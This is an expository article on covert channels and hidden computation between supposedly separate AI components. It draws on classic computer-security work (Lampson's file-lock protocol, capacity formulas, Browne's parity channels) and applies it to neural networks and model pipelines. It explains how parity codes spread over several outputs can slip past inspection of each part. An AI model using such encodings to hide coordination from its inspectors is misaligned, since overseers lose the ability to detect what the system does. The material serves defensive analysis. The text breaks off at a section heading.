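# Hidden computation through thin channels between supposedly separate model components

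## What a thin channel is and why it matters for inspection

Hidden computation through thin channels is the possibility that an AI system made of separate parts does something that inspecting each part alone would miss. The parts might be two models in a pipeline or groups of layers inside one neural network. Designers treat them as separate and inspectors check them separately, but small interactions remain between them. The subject draws on information theory, research into the insides of neural networks, and computer security, where people have worried for half a century about programs that pass information by unplanned routes.

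Suppose a company pays its bills with two models. An intake model reads each invoice and writes a short record with the supplier, amount, bank account and due date. A payment model takes the record, runs one of two account checks, and pays. The full check compares the account number with the one on file, and holds the payment for human review if none is on file. The quick check only confirms that the number is well formed. The intake model writes some dates as "3 March" and others as "March 3", and the payment model runs the quick check whenever the month comes first.

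An inspector who examines only the intake model finds accurate records with inconsistently formatted dates. An inspector who examines only the payment model, using test records with randomly assigned date formats, finds that it does less work on some checks and that few bad payments get through as a result. Neither inspector sees that the intake model writes dates in the form "March 3" exactly when the supplier is new. Together, the two models pay new suppliers with almost no checks, even though checks matter most for those suppliers. The dangerous rule exists only in the pair, because the intake model recognises new suppliers and the payment model reduces its checks in response to the date format.

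Part-by-part inspection, or judging a system by examining each component or channel on its own, is popular for good reasons. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, notes that modularity lets people understand a model by analysing its parts separately. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists building systems from smaller verified components among the routes to AI with guaranteed safety. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from accident research to AI, warns that checking components against their specifications does not generally capture how the assembled system will behave in real use.

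*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal proof that agents can pass inspection separately and still be unsafe together. One agent has capability *u₁*, another has capability *u₂*, and a forbidden outcome *f* requires both. Neither agent can reach *f* alone, so each passes its inspection, but the pair can reach it. The example is deliberately small, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known the pattern for decades. Dependencies that require several capabilities at once are also common. Spera found them in 42.6% of recorded runs in which AI systems used several tools, though those runs were not necessarily dangerous. The proof pools the two agents' capabilities, so it leaves open how much must pass between them before they can reach *f*, which is the quantity that matters when designers have tried to keep the parts separate.

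### Components and channels

A component is any part of a system that people treat as separate when designing or inspecting it, such as a program, a model in a pipeline or a group of layers. The system's behaviour need not follow these divisions.

A channel is any way in which one component's state can change what another component receives. In the invoice record, the due date is a channel, and so is the order of its day and month. The designers meant only the date to carry information. The order is a covert channel, which is a channel that nobody meant or authorised to carry information. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the term for programs on a shared computer, which can signal to each other by affecting the machine's speed.

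A channel is thin when each use can carry little information compared with what the components at either end process internally. The date order is about as thin as a channel can be, because it has only two settings per invoice.

### Measuring a channel in bits

The theory that puts a number on "little" goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable:

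$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

Here *p(x)* is the probability of each value that *X* can take, and the result is in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If one invoice in four comes from a new supplier, the question "new or known?" has an entropy of 0.81 bits, which is less than 1 because "known" is the better guess.

Mutual information is how many bits, on average, knowing one variable tells you about another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, define it as a drop in entropy:

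$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Y* is known. If the intake model always follows its habit, the date order shows whether the supplier is new, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is the full 0.81 bit. If a faulty formatting script between the two models swaps the order at random in 10% of records, the supplier is 75% likely to be new when the date reads "March 3" and about 4% likely when it reads "3 March". On average 0.40 bit of uncertainty remains, so the date order now carries 0.41 bit.

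Capacity is the largest mutual information per use that a channel allows, over all ways of using it. MacKay (2003), in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, a standard textbook, treats exactly this kind of channel, in which noise flips each bit with some fixed probability *f*. Its capacity is

$$C(f) = 1 - \left[f \log_2 \frac{1}{f} + (1-f)\log_2 \frac{1}{1-f}\right]$$

The part in brackets is the entropy of the noise. For *f* = 0.1 it is 0.47, which leaves a capacity of about 0.53 bit. A sender reaches that capacity by using the two settings equally often. The intake model conveys only 0.41 bit because new suppliers turn up only a quarter of the time. At *f* = 0.5 the capacity is zero, since the output is equally likely to be either value whatever the sender does.

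Noise makes a channel thinner without closing it. If the sender transmits each bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate on the 10% channel falls to about 3%, but each bit takes three uses. Repetition is a crude method, and MacKay then presents Shannon's much stronger result that, at any rate below capacity, long enough codes can make the error rate arbitrarily low. Lampson had already noted in 1973 that any nonzero effect is enough for a covert channel, although the data rate may be very low. At 0.53 bit per use, a thousand invoices could carry about 530 bits, or some 66 characters of ordinary text. Shannon's theorem guarantees only that good codes exist, so it would take experiments to find out whether two trained components would ever settle on one.

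### Layers, hidden states and joint training

The components are often parts of neural networks. A layer is one stage of a neural network. It takes in a list of numbers, performs a calculation using constants set by training (the parameters), and outputs another list. The hidden state is the list of numbers that the network passes from one layer, or one step, to the next. It is called "hidden" only because it is neither the network's input nor its final output.

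In transformers, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds its result to the hidden state and leaves what was there in place:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where *h* is the hidden state after layer *ℓ* and *F* is that layer's calculation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes each layer as reading from this running sum, computing something locally and writing the result back. Barez and colleagues call the sum a "shared communication channel". Something an early layer writes can stay available to much later ones. Anyone who draws a boundary between components inside a transformer therefore draws it across a channel that the network depends on for its ordinary work, and the channel is not a thin one unless somebody makes it thin.

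Joint training adjusts the parameters of several components together to lower a single loss, a number that measures how bad the final output is. The loss usually doesn't constrain what the components pass to each other.

### What could cross, what does cross, and whether it matters

Showing that two components are coordinating takes more evidence than showing that a channel exists between them. It requires answering three further questions, which call for different kinds of evidence.

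An analyst can often bound a channel's capacity, the amount of information that could cross it, from the interface alone. A field with two settings carries at most 1 bit per use, whatever components it connects. Inspecting the components cannot give so firm a guarantee. The actual capacity can be lower than this bound, depending on what other information the receiver has. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) analyzes a machine with a single switch that any of several users can flip. A user who can account for everyone else's flips receives up to one bit from the sender, while a user for whom the others' flips are as unpredictable as a coin toss receives nothing. The worst-case figure is the safe one to use, but it can greatly overstate the capacity.

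Mutual information measures how much information actually crosses the channel in the trained system, on the inputs it receives. Researchers often look for this information with a probe, a small model trained to recover some fact from another model's hidden state. A successful probe is good evidence that the information is there. But *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that failure is poor evidence of its absence, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for a small probe.

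A probe cannot establish whether the receiver uses the information that crosses the channel. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the information someone can decode from a hidden state and the information that later computation uses. To test for use, they recommend removing or changing the information and observing the effect downstream. In the invoice system, an inspector would rewrite "March 3" as "3 March", leave the rest of the record alone, and see whether the payment model went back to the full check.

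Probing a model's states and replacing them can give different results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the states belonging to the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count from these states with high accuracy, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. Someone using only probes would have wrongly flagged the final layer and missed the middle ones.

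Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues note that later parts of a network can partly compensate after researchers disable an earlier one, so a small effect does not prove that the disabled part was idle. A large effect shows that the part matters but not what it was doing. Still, the most convincing evidence one can realistically get is a change in the receiver's behaviour after researchers change only the channel. Without such a test, a capacity figure shows only how much information the channel could carry.

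### Messages and divided work

Two things can go wrong across a channel, and inspecting each component separately works better for one than for the other. The first is a leaked message, in which one component passes information it already holds to another component or to an outsider. For example, the intake model might encode a supplier's account number in the date order of successive invoices. The whole number would exist inside the intake model, so a sufficiently thorough inspection of that model could find it.

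In a hidden computation, the components divide the work between them. Suppose one model processes a supplier's invoices from January to June, another processes those from July to December, and neither is supposed to track yearly spending. The first model uses a spare bit to pass on whether its subtotal was above a threshold. The bit is meaningless alone, but the second model combines it with its own subtotal to treat big suppliers differently from small ones. An inspector who searches either model for a yearly total will not find one, because neither model holds it.

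Parts that divide work can also need little communication, since each does most of its share locally and passes on only a result. The amount they communicate is therefore a bad guide to how much they accomplish together. The original invoice system falls between the two cases. The supplier's status crosses as a plain one-bit message, but neither model contains the rule "check new suppliers least".

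### Hidden does not mean intended

A computation or channel is "hidden" if the inspection actually carried out missed it. People who look at one model at a time miss the date order, but a test of the whole system that included new suppliers with wrong account numbers would catch it. The word "hidden" does not imply that anything in the system aims to conceal.

Training alone can produce such a channel. The full check delays every payment to a new supplier because there is no account on file to compare. If the company trained the two models jointly with a loss that counted late payments, and fraud was too rare in the training data to noticeably affect that loss, any signal that let the payment model skip the hold would lower the loss. The date order was free to vary, so training could make it that signal without any engineer choosing it. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models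 learn, but not what they learn."

Computer security began by assuming the opposite, that a program's owner wants to smuggle data out. An adversary can deliberately choose a good code and may look for a channel the inspectors forgot, so we should expect a channel to be used more fully when someone intends to exploit it. Its capacity is still 0.53 bit, whether a spy set up the signal or it arose by chance during optimisation.

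## Programs confined on a shared computer

Computer scientists first studied thin channels on machines that ran many people's programs at once. In Lampson's 1973 note, a customer wants to process confidential data, such as a company's payroll, with somebody else's program, which Lampson calls the service. The operating system can keep the service away from every file that the customer has not opened to it. But the service has to read the payroll to do its job, and it might pass what it reads to its owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He pointed out that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a malfunction, which gives the customer wrong outputs to complain about.

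### Lampson's escape routes

Some of the routes on Lampson's list are simple, and an operating system can forbid them. The service can keep the data in its own memory until its owner next calls it, write the data into a file in the owner's directory, or send a message to a program that the owner is running. The bill is harder to block because the owner has to receive one, and the service can encode data in the amount. Lampson thought a strict format for bills could cut this leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits. Eliminating it would require the customer to determine the bill. He defended this idea by noting that industry already buys goods this way: the vendor publishes its terms, the customer works out the price and sends a purchase order, and the vendor can refuse it.

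Lampson credits two subtler routes to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. One uses the locks that stop programs from interfering with each other's files. In the other, the service varies the load on the machine by alternating between heavy calculation and heavy input and output, and a second program running at the same time detects the changes in performance.

Lampson reserved the word "covert" for signals like the load and counted the file lock as misused storage. Later usage is broader. The criteria that the US Department of Defense adopted in 1985 for evaluating secure computers include *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which divides covert channels by what carries the signal. In a storage channel, one program directly or indirectly writes to a storage location that another program reads. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of the machine so that another program's response times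 change. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a government handbook on applying the criteria, Gligor (1993) keeps this distinction for consistency but concedes that it has no fundamental basis in theory.

### A file lock as a shared bit

If the operating system won't let one program write to a file while another is reading it, a service can signal to its owner through files that it may only read. The service can't leave a message in their contents, but both it and the owner's program, which may write to the files, can open or close a file and check whether the other has it open. Holding a file open sets a bit to 1, and closing it sets the bit to 0. To check the bit, a program tries to open the file. The bit is 1 if the attempt is refused and 0 if it succeeds, in which case the program immediately closes the file again.

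Lampson's protocol uses three files. One, *data*, holds the bit itself, while *sendclock* and *receiveclock* keep the two programs in step. To send one bit, the programs do the following:

1. The service opens *data* if the bit is 1 and leaves it closed if the bit is 0. It then opens *sendclock*.
2. The owner's program keeps trying *sendclock* until it meets a refusal. It then tries *data*, notes the result as the received bit, and opens *receiveclock*.
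3. The service finds *receiveclock* in use, which tells it that the bit has arrived, and closes *sendclock*.
4. The owner's program finds *sendclock* free and closes *receiveclock*.
5. The service finds *receiveclock* free and starts on the next bit.

Without the two clocks, the owner's program could not tell one long 1 from two 1s in a row. Neither program writes anything to the files, so an inspector who compared the files' contents before and after would find no difference.

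Lampson proposes that the system copy a file whenever someone else tries to write to it while the service is reading it. The service continues with the copy and the owner's program can always open the original, so that program's test always gives 0. This fixes the file lock, but Lampson thinks the main difficulty is identifying all the other kinds of storage that an operating system maintains and that programs could use in the same way.

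### Finding the channels

In 1983 Kemmerer proposed a systematic way to search, the shared resource matrix. As Gligor describes it, an analyst lists the attributes of every shared resource and the operations that programs can call, then marks which operations read (R) or modify (M) each attribute. Here is a small matrix for the file example, with the addition of a log that shows when the system last refused to open a file:

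| Attribute | Open | Close | Read | Write | Show log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | | | R | M | |
| Whether the file is open | R, M | M | | | (R) |
| Time of last refusal | M | | | | R |

The R in brackets marks an indirect reading. "Show log" doesn't directly check whether the file is open. But "Open" updates the refusal time only if the file is already open, so anyone who sees the refusal time change learns that the file was open. The analyst has to add an R for every such indirect reading.

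A row is a potential channel if one program can modify the attribute, another can read it, and the security policy forbids that flow of information. The contents are harmless here because the access rules already control who reads and writes them. The second row is Fraser's lock. The third row is a separate channel, in which the service can deliberately request a file that is in use and the owner's program can check the log to see whether the refusal time has changed. Lampson's copying remedy would not stop this, because the service could still be refused when it tried to read a file that another program was writing.

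The matrix is only as complete as the description of the system behind it. For three variables in Secure Xenix, a security-hardened version of Unix, Gligor compares an analysis based on the reference manuals with an automated analysis of the source code. The second found relevant operations that the first had missed, about half of the total for one variable and a third for another. Tools that trace flows without considering what the code means flag too many. One left 68 suspicious flows in a Honeywell system, of which only 14 caused covert channels. Another flagged 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and 116 were false alarms.

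### Measuring the flow

The matrix shows that a channel may exist but not how much it can carry. The leading formal test of the 1980s had the same limitation. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference test, published in 1982, asks what would happen if someone deleted every input that user *X* had ever entered. *X* does not interfere with user *Y* if *Y* would see the same outputs anyway:

$$Y(w) = Y(w/X) \quad \text{for every sequence of inputs } w$$

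Here *w/X* is the sequence that remains after the deletion. In 1987 Millen connected this test to Shannon's theory by treating the whole computer as a channel from *X* to *Y*. One use of the channel is the period between two outputs to *Y*, and the channel's input is everything that *X* enters in that period. If *X* does not interfere with *Y*, then *Y*'s output depends only on what the other users do. If their actions are also independent of *X*'s, the mutual information between *X*'s input and *Y*'s output is zero.

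*X* can interfere with *Y* even when the capacity of the channel between them is zero, as Millen's machine with a single switch shows. A flip by *X* always changes what *Y* sees, but the other users' flips can be so unpredictable that *Y* learns nothing about what *X* did. Noninterference doesn't take the predictability of those users into account, so it is a safe test, but it also rejects some systems whose capacity is zero.

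Millen's capacities are in bits per use, and anyone worried about a leak also wants to know the rate per unit of time. Some symbols take longer to send than others. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, therefore divide the mutual information by the average time per symbol, *E*(*T*), and take the largest value that the sender can reach by varying how often it uses each symbol:

$$C_t = \max \frac{I(X;Y)}{E(T)}$$

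On a noiseless channel where a 0 takes one clock tick and a 1 takes two, a sender who uses them equally often conveys 1 bit every 1.5 ticks, or 0.667 bits per tick. The sender can convey information faster by sending 0s more often. If 61.8% of the symbols are 0s, each symbol conveys only 0.959 bits but takes 1.382 ticks on average, which gives the channel's capacity of 0.694 bits per tick.

Gligor explains another way to get there, which Millen published in 1989. Count the messages, *N*(*t*), that take exactly *t* ticks. Each begins either with a 0, which leaves *t* − 1 ticks for the rest, or with a 1, which leaves *t* − 2:

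$$N(t) = N(t-1) + N(t-2)$$

These are the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 per tick in the long run. The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, again 0.694. The counting method also works when the time a symbol takes depends on the symbol before it, as it often does in practice.

Gligor applies it to a real channel in Secure Xenix, running on an IBM personal computer. The sender signals by filling the system's table of files in use or leaving a space in it, and the receiver reads the signal by trying to open a file. Most symbols take about 18 milliseconds, but changing the table from "space left" to "full" takes 30 milliseconds because the sender has to open a file first. The channel's capacity is 47.63 bits per second. A simpler formula that assumes equal use of 0s and 1s gives 47.28, so clever coding gains the sender almost nothing here. Clever coding helps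 more when designers have slowed down only some of the operations a channel uses.

### Official limits and the cost of meeting them

*A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets out how fast a leak has to be before it matters. It classes rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and a system hardly deserves to be called secure if secrets can leave it as fast as a common device normally produces output. It considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. Many such channels are deeply built into a system's design, and closing them could cost a lot. Wherever possible, the system should also be able to record the use of channels that may exceed one bit in ten seconds. The Secure Xenix channel is below the "high" threshold but almost fifty times faster than the acceptable rate.

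Gligor admits that the figures of 1 and 0.1 bit per second "are not justified based on any specific policy" and gives two examples where a fixed limit would fit badly. In one, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each about 2 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" mark, would leak up to 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the total. Gligor considers this threat negligible, especially since such long use of the channel would probably show up in the records. In the other, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bit per second would leak a whole key in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bit per second, so that a key would expire before it fully leaked.

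Auditors generally can't recover a message from records of a channel's use, because the sender can encrypt it, and the only patterns they can confidently dismiss as noise are constant streams of 0s or 1s. The limits apply to each channel separately. Channels that run in parallel can carry roughly the sum of their rates, but the criteria do not require developers to add them up. Browne (1994), in *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis*, notes that analysts typically study covert channels in isolation.

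Slowing a channel can disrupt legitimate work because the mechanism behind it often serves a useful purpose. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which a user with low clearance can update a record only if every user with a higher-level copy agrees. A planted program at a higher level can send a 1 by voting against the update and a 0 by voting for it. If the designers made every user vote against updates at random 10% of the time, many 0s would arrive as 1s. With 13 other users voting, the capacity would fall from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. But even without a planted program, a legitimate update would then need nearly five attempts on average. Other kinds of noise are much less disruptive. Gligor reports that "fuzzy time", which randomises the relation between real time and the time that programs can observe, slowed a VAX computer by only 5–6%.

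### Short messages and zero capacity

A low capacity may still not be safe. Moskowitz and Kang point out that capacity describes the long run, which suits someone worried about large files leaking over a long period. They construct a noiseless channel on which the first bit takes 1 tick, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity is

$$C_t = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{n}{2^n - 1} = 0$$

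Yet a 4-bit message gets through perfectly in 15 ticks. They also mention a channel that carries 100 bits without error in its first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, but it could leak an entire 64-bit key in that first tick. Gligor had discussed such short-lived channels a year earlier, but regarded them as a real threat only if they could leak a large volume of data.

Moskowitz and Kang propose a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It specifies which leaks a system's owner will tolerate, based on the message's length in bits, how long it takes to leak and how accurately it arrives. For the encryption keys, the owner might rule out any leak of 64 bits within eight hours that is accurate enough to reconstruct the key. Accuracy matters because a badly garbled key may be useless, while a blurred satellite image could still reveal a good deal. Moskowitz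 and Kang left the detailed trade-offs between this criterion and performance for future work.

Moskowitz and Kang offer one device that limits the leaking of short messages, a buffer they call the pump. It takes messages from a low-clearance program and delivers them to a high-clearance one. The pump acknowledges each message itself, after a random delay based on the high-clearance program's recent average response time. The high-clearance program can therefore influence the delays only through that average, which makes it very hard to leak even a short message quickly. Moskowitz and Kang say the pump does this without sacrificing performance when the two programs respond at about the same speed.

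Carrara and Adams (2016), in *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, distinguish systems by the kind of leak that harms them. A small, fixed amount of information is enough to compromise a fixed-source system, such as a key generator. A continuous-source system, which might be a live video feed, is compromised only if information leaks at a high enough sustained rate. Channel capacity, which measures a rate, suits the video feed much better than the key generator. Carrara and Adams propose replacing it with a measure they call steganographic capacity, particularly for fixed-source systems.

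### What carries over to neural networks

A shared resource creates a channel even if nobody intended to communicate through it, and this is the lesson that applies most directly to models. The file lock was meant to protect files, and the database vote was meant to keep copies consistent. The layers of a transformer share a hidden state, and an analyst could draw up a matrix for them by listing everything that one component can alter and that affects another component's output. The list should include both the data and facts about it, such as the order in which items arrive or which of several routes they take, since these are as easy to overlook as whether a file is open.

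The problem of short messages carries over too. The payment model in the invoice example needs only one bit to choose between its two checks. A channel that worked for only one invoice would have zero capacity, but the company could still lose its money on that invoice.

Other assumptions fit neural networks less well. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that a spy may need to plant two Trojan horses, programs with hidden functions, one to feed secret data into the channel and another to reconstruct it. The two programs also have to agree on a code. Joint training requires neither the planting nor the agreement, as in the invoice example. Gligor treats some channels as a minor threat because spies would find them awkward to use. That is less reassuring for a network, because training can try many small adjustments at both ends. But training doesn't push a network to use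 a channel unless doing so lowers the loss.

Time also matters less inside a network. The layers run in a fixed order, and a layer's output depends on the numbers it receives, not on when they arrive. Components therefore don't need anything like *sendclock* and *receiveclock*, two of Lampson's three files, and the official limits in bits per second have no direct equivalent. Bits per token or per decision are more informative, because a faster chip would raise the rate per second without giving the receiving component more information for each decision. Timing can still matter between separate models that share a machine, where the older analysis applies largely unchanged.

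Secure computers have an explicit policy about who may learn what, whereas the designers of a neural network rarely write down which facts one layer may pass to the next. Gligor stresses that the same flow of information can be covert under one policy and authorised under another. An analyst can still measure what passes between layers, but cannot say how much of it is leakage (information the interface is not supposed to carry) until someone decides what the interface is for.

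## Three outputs that leak only when read together

Several covert channels running in parallel can carry more than any one of them, even when each has zero capacity on its own. Browne built a small example in 1994 in which every channel with fewer than three outputs has zero capacity, but the system as a whole leaks.

### Four secrets and eight patterns

Browne's machine has two secret input bits and three public output bits. At each tick of a clock it reads the inputs and produces three outputs at random, with probabilities that depend on the inputs. There are four possible secrets, so there are four probability tables, each covering the eight patterns from 000 to 111. Within a table, a pattern's probability depends only on its parity, which is whether it contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The four tables therefore fit into one:

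| Secret inputs | Each even pattern (000, 011, 101, 110) | Each odd pattern (001, 010, 100, 111) | Chance of odd parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3/56 | 11/56 | 11/14 ≈ 0.79 |
| 0, 1 | 13/72 | 5/72 | 5/18 ≈ 0.28 |
| 1, 0 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 1, 1 | 1/32 | 7/32 | 7/8 ≈ 0.88 |

Suppose an observer watches only outputs 1 and 2 and sees two 0s. The full pattern is either 000, which is even, or 001, which is odd. If the secret is 0, 0, the chance of seeing two 0s is 3/56 + 11/56 = 1/4. If the secret is 0, 1, it is 13/72 + 5/72 = 1/4, and the other two secrets also give 1/4. The same holds for any two outputs and any values they take, because fixing two bits always leaves one even pattern and one odd one. So any two outputs behave like two fair coins whatever the secret is, and any single output behaves like one. An observer who sees only two of the outputs therefore learns nothing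 about the secret, however long they watch.

Someone who watches all three outputs can count how often their parity is odd. It is odd on about 28% of ticks if the inputs stay at 0, 1, and on about 88% if they stay at 1, 1.

### How much the parity carries

Browne showed that the whole system's capacity is above zero but did not calculate it. The calculation is short because patterns of the same parity are equally likely and only the parity carries information. A sender gets the highest rate by using only the secrets (0, 1) and (1, 1), whose chances of odd parity are furthest apart. The other two secrets have chances between these, so sending one of them has the same effect as choosing at random between the two extremes, which only adds noise.

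That leaves a channel with two inputs and two outputs. Macchiavello and Sacchi (2019), in *Efficient accessible bounds to the classical capacity of quantum channels*, note that the best mix of inputs for such a channel has an exact solution. Let *a* be the fraction of ticks on which the sender uses 1, 1, let *r* be the resulting overall chance of odd parity, and let *h* be the entropy of a yes-or-no variable. The capacity is

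$$C = \max_a \left[h(r) - a\,h\!\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right) - (1-a)\,h\!\left(\tfrac{5}{18}\right)\right]$$

The maximum is at *a* ≈ 0.52, where *C* = 0.977 − 0.692, or about 0.29 bit per tick. If nobody is trying to signal and the four secrets are equally likely at each tick, the outputs reveal about 0.17 bit.

At a capacity of 0.29 bits per tick, one bit should take about three and a half ticks, but a single bit takes longer because it can't benefit from long codes. The sender holds the inputs at 0, 1 or at 1, 1, and the receiver counts the odd ticks. After four ticks, a receiver that guesses 1, 1 when at least three were odd is still wrong 7 or 8% of the time. After 14 ticks, with a threshold of nine odd ticks, the error rate is below 0.5% for either message.

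### Parity as a code

Browne's tables are a noisy version of an exact code. In the exact code, the first two outputs are fair coin tosses, and the third makes the total number of 1s odd exactly when a secret bit is 1. Any two outputs are still fair coin tosses, but all three together reveal the secret with certainty, so the code leaks a full bit per use.

The invoice system could carry such a code. The intake model might choose the order of the date, whether to write the supplier's name in capitals, and whether to write "100" or "100.00". Suppose it made two of these choices at random and chose the third so that the parity of all three encoded whether the supplier was new. An inspector who compared any one or two of the choices with the supplier's status would find no relation, but a payment model that combined all three could identify every new supplier.

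Cryptographers use the same idea on purpose. Shamir (1979) described how to divide data into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them reconstruct it, while *k* − 1 leave every possible value equally likely. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives a two-piece case. One piece is a random bit, and the other is the secret bit, flipped if the random bit is 1. The pieces carry one bit of information about the secret, but only when read together.

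Information is synergistic if it is available only from several sources together. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) contrast it with unique information, which is available from one source alone, and redundant information, which is available from each of several sources. Everything Browne's machine leaks is synergistic. Searching for such information by brute force quickly becomes impractical, because the number of combinations to check grows from seven for three outputs to more than a million for twenty. Riedl and Rosas note that a full decomposition into unique, redundant and synergistic parts is intractable for six or more sources.

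Browne hoped the mathematics might make up for this. He proved that for any number of secret inputs and outputs, some system leaks only when an observer reads every output. His construction starts with all patterns equally likely, then moves a little probability from the odd patterns to the even ones, by an amount that depends on the secret. The amount moved per pattern gets smaller as outputs are added, and Browne suspected the total leak shrinks too. If so, an extensive search that found only weak channels would be reassuring.

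But the number of patterns grows as fast as the amount per pattern shrinks, so the chance of odd parity, and therefore the capacity, doesn't depend on the number of outputs. Adding secret inputs raises the capacity of Browne's construction from about 0.026 bit with two inputs towards a limit of about 0.049 bit. The exact parity code carries a full bit for any number of outputs.

Parity codes are vulnerable to noise because flipping any one output reverses the parity. If a faulty script flips each of the three formatting choices 10% of the time, the capacity of the exact code falls from 1 bit to 0.20, compared with 0.53 for the date order used alone. A code spread over ten choices would carry only 0.008 bit. Riedl and Rosas make the general point that synergistic information is fragile while redundant information is robust. Spreading a parity code over more outputs makes it harder to find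 by examining the parts, but also easier to disrupt.

### Has the analyst found enough channels?

Browne distinguishes the scope problem, which is whether the analyst's list of channels accounts for everything the system leaks, from the quantification problem, which is how much those channels carry together. The paper is mainly about scope.

Browne calls a list of channels complete if, once an observer has read all of them together, the rest of the output reveals nothing more about the secret. In symbols,

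$$P(S \mid O, C, V) = P(S \mid C, V)$$

where *S* is the protected information, *O* the system's whole output, *C* the joint readings of the listed channels, and *V* whatever the observer is authorised to know. A complete list need not contain every channel, and adding channels to it never makes it incomplete. Browne compares it to a basis in linear algebra, a set of vectors from which one can build all the others, except that complete lists for the same system can differ in length.

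Browne then imagines two analysts who find the three-output machine too complex to analyze as a whole, so each lists channels within it, all of which have zero capacity. Analyst A's list is longer and includes channels that combine outputs, but it is incomplete because none of them involves output 2. Analyst B's list is much shorter but complete, because it covers all three outputs. The joint readings of B's channels determine the whole output, and therefore its parity. A's channels leave the parity undetermined, however many ways A combines outputs 1 and 3.

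### The entropy conservation law

Browne's test for completeness works like a set of accounts. For any observer who knows at least everything they are authorised to know,

$$\text{output uncertainty} = \text{covert-channel uncertainty} + \text{noise}$$

The list of channels is complete if and only if this balances for every such observer, including those with unauthorised knowledge. The "noise" is the uncertainty about the output that remains after an observer without that knowledge has read the listed channels. Real noise is equally unpredictable to everyone, so unauthorised knowledge should not help to predict it.

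Take an observer who already knows the secret, and suppose the four secrets are equally likely. The accounts for one tick, in bits, are as follows:

| Channels listed | Output uncertainty | Covert-channel uncertainty | Noise | Sum of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 and 3 (the most A can cover) | 2.74 | 2.00 | 0.91 | 2.91 |
| Outputs 1, 2 and 3 (B) | 2.74 | 2.74 | 0 | 2.74 |
| Parity only | 2.74 | 0.74 | 2.00 | 2.74 |

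A treats what remains of output 2 as 0.91 bit of noise, but someone who knows the secret can partly predict it, leaving only 0.74 bit of uncertainty. The difference of 0.17 bit is what the machine leaks per tick.

The last row shows that a single well-chosen channel can be a complete list. This parity list is more useful than B's because its capacity equals that of the whole system. Under B's list, all the randomness in the output counts as covert-channel activity, including 2 bits that the parity list correctly leaves as harmless noise. Browne considers complete lists better when they attribute more of the output to noise, but the theory gives no method for finding them.

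Browne concedes that completeness may not always help in practice. B's list is complete and every channel on it has zero capacity, yet the system still leaks. For some systems, the only way to show that a list is incomplete may be to find the missing channel. Browne therefore suggests designing systems so that it is easy to prove a list complete, instead of searching for a complete list afterwards.

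If one neural network passes another exactly twenty numbers and nothing else, those numbers are a complete list of what passes between them. An inspector still has to measure how much information the numbers carry together, which testing them one by one does not do.

### Which bounds add up

There is a condition under which adding up the leaks of the parts is safe. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, study systems whose outputs respond to the same secret. For two outputs, or two groups of outputs, *Y₁* and *Y₂*, a step in their proof amounts to

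$$I(S;Y_1,Y_2) = I(S;Y_1) + I(S;Y_2) + \big[I(Y_1;Y_2 \mid S) - I(Y_1;Y_2)\big]$$

The bracket is how closely the outputs are related when the secret is known, minus how closely they are related when it isn't. If the outputs are independent once the secret is fixed, the first term is zero and the bracket cannot be positive. The outputs together then leak no more than the sum of their separate leaks.

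Browne's outputs violate this condition. Let *Y₁* be outputs 1 and 2 together, and *Y₂* be output 3. Each leaks nothing on its own, and the bracket is 0.261 − 0.087 = 0.174 bit, which is the entire leak. There is no general reason to expect outputs that one network computes together to be independent, so an inspector needs to check for independence before adding up their leaks.

Limits on the size of an interface do add up without any such condition. Three binary outputs have eight possible patterns, so together they can carry at most 3 bits. In Browne's case the limit is 1 bit, because outputs 1 and 2 reveal nothing and output 3 can add at most 1 bit. The exact parity code reaches that limit. A limit on what the joint output reveals also covers every part of it, since anyone who has the whole output can compute any part. An inspector can therefore safely add up how many bits each output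 can hold, or measure the leak from all the outputs together, but finding that each output leaks nothing on its own establishes much less.

### Do trained systems produce such codes?

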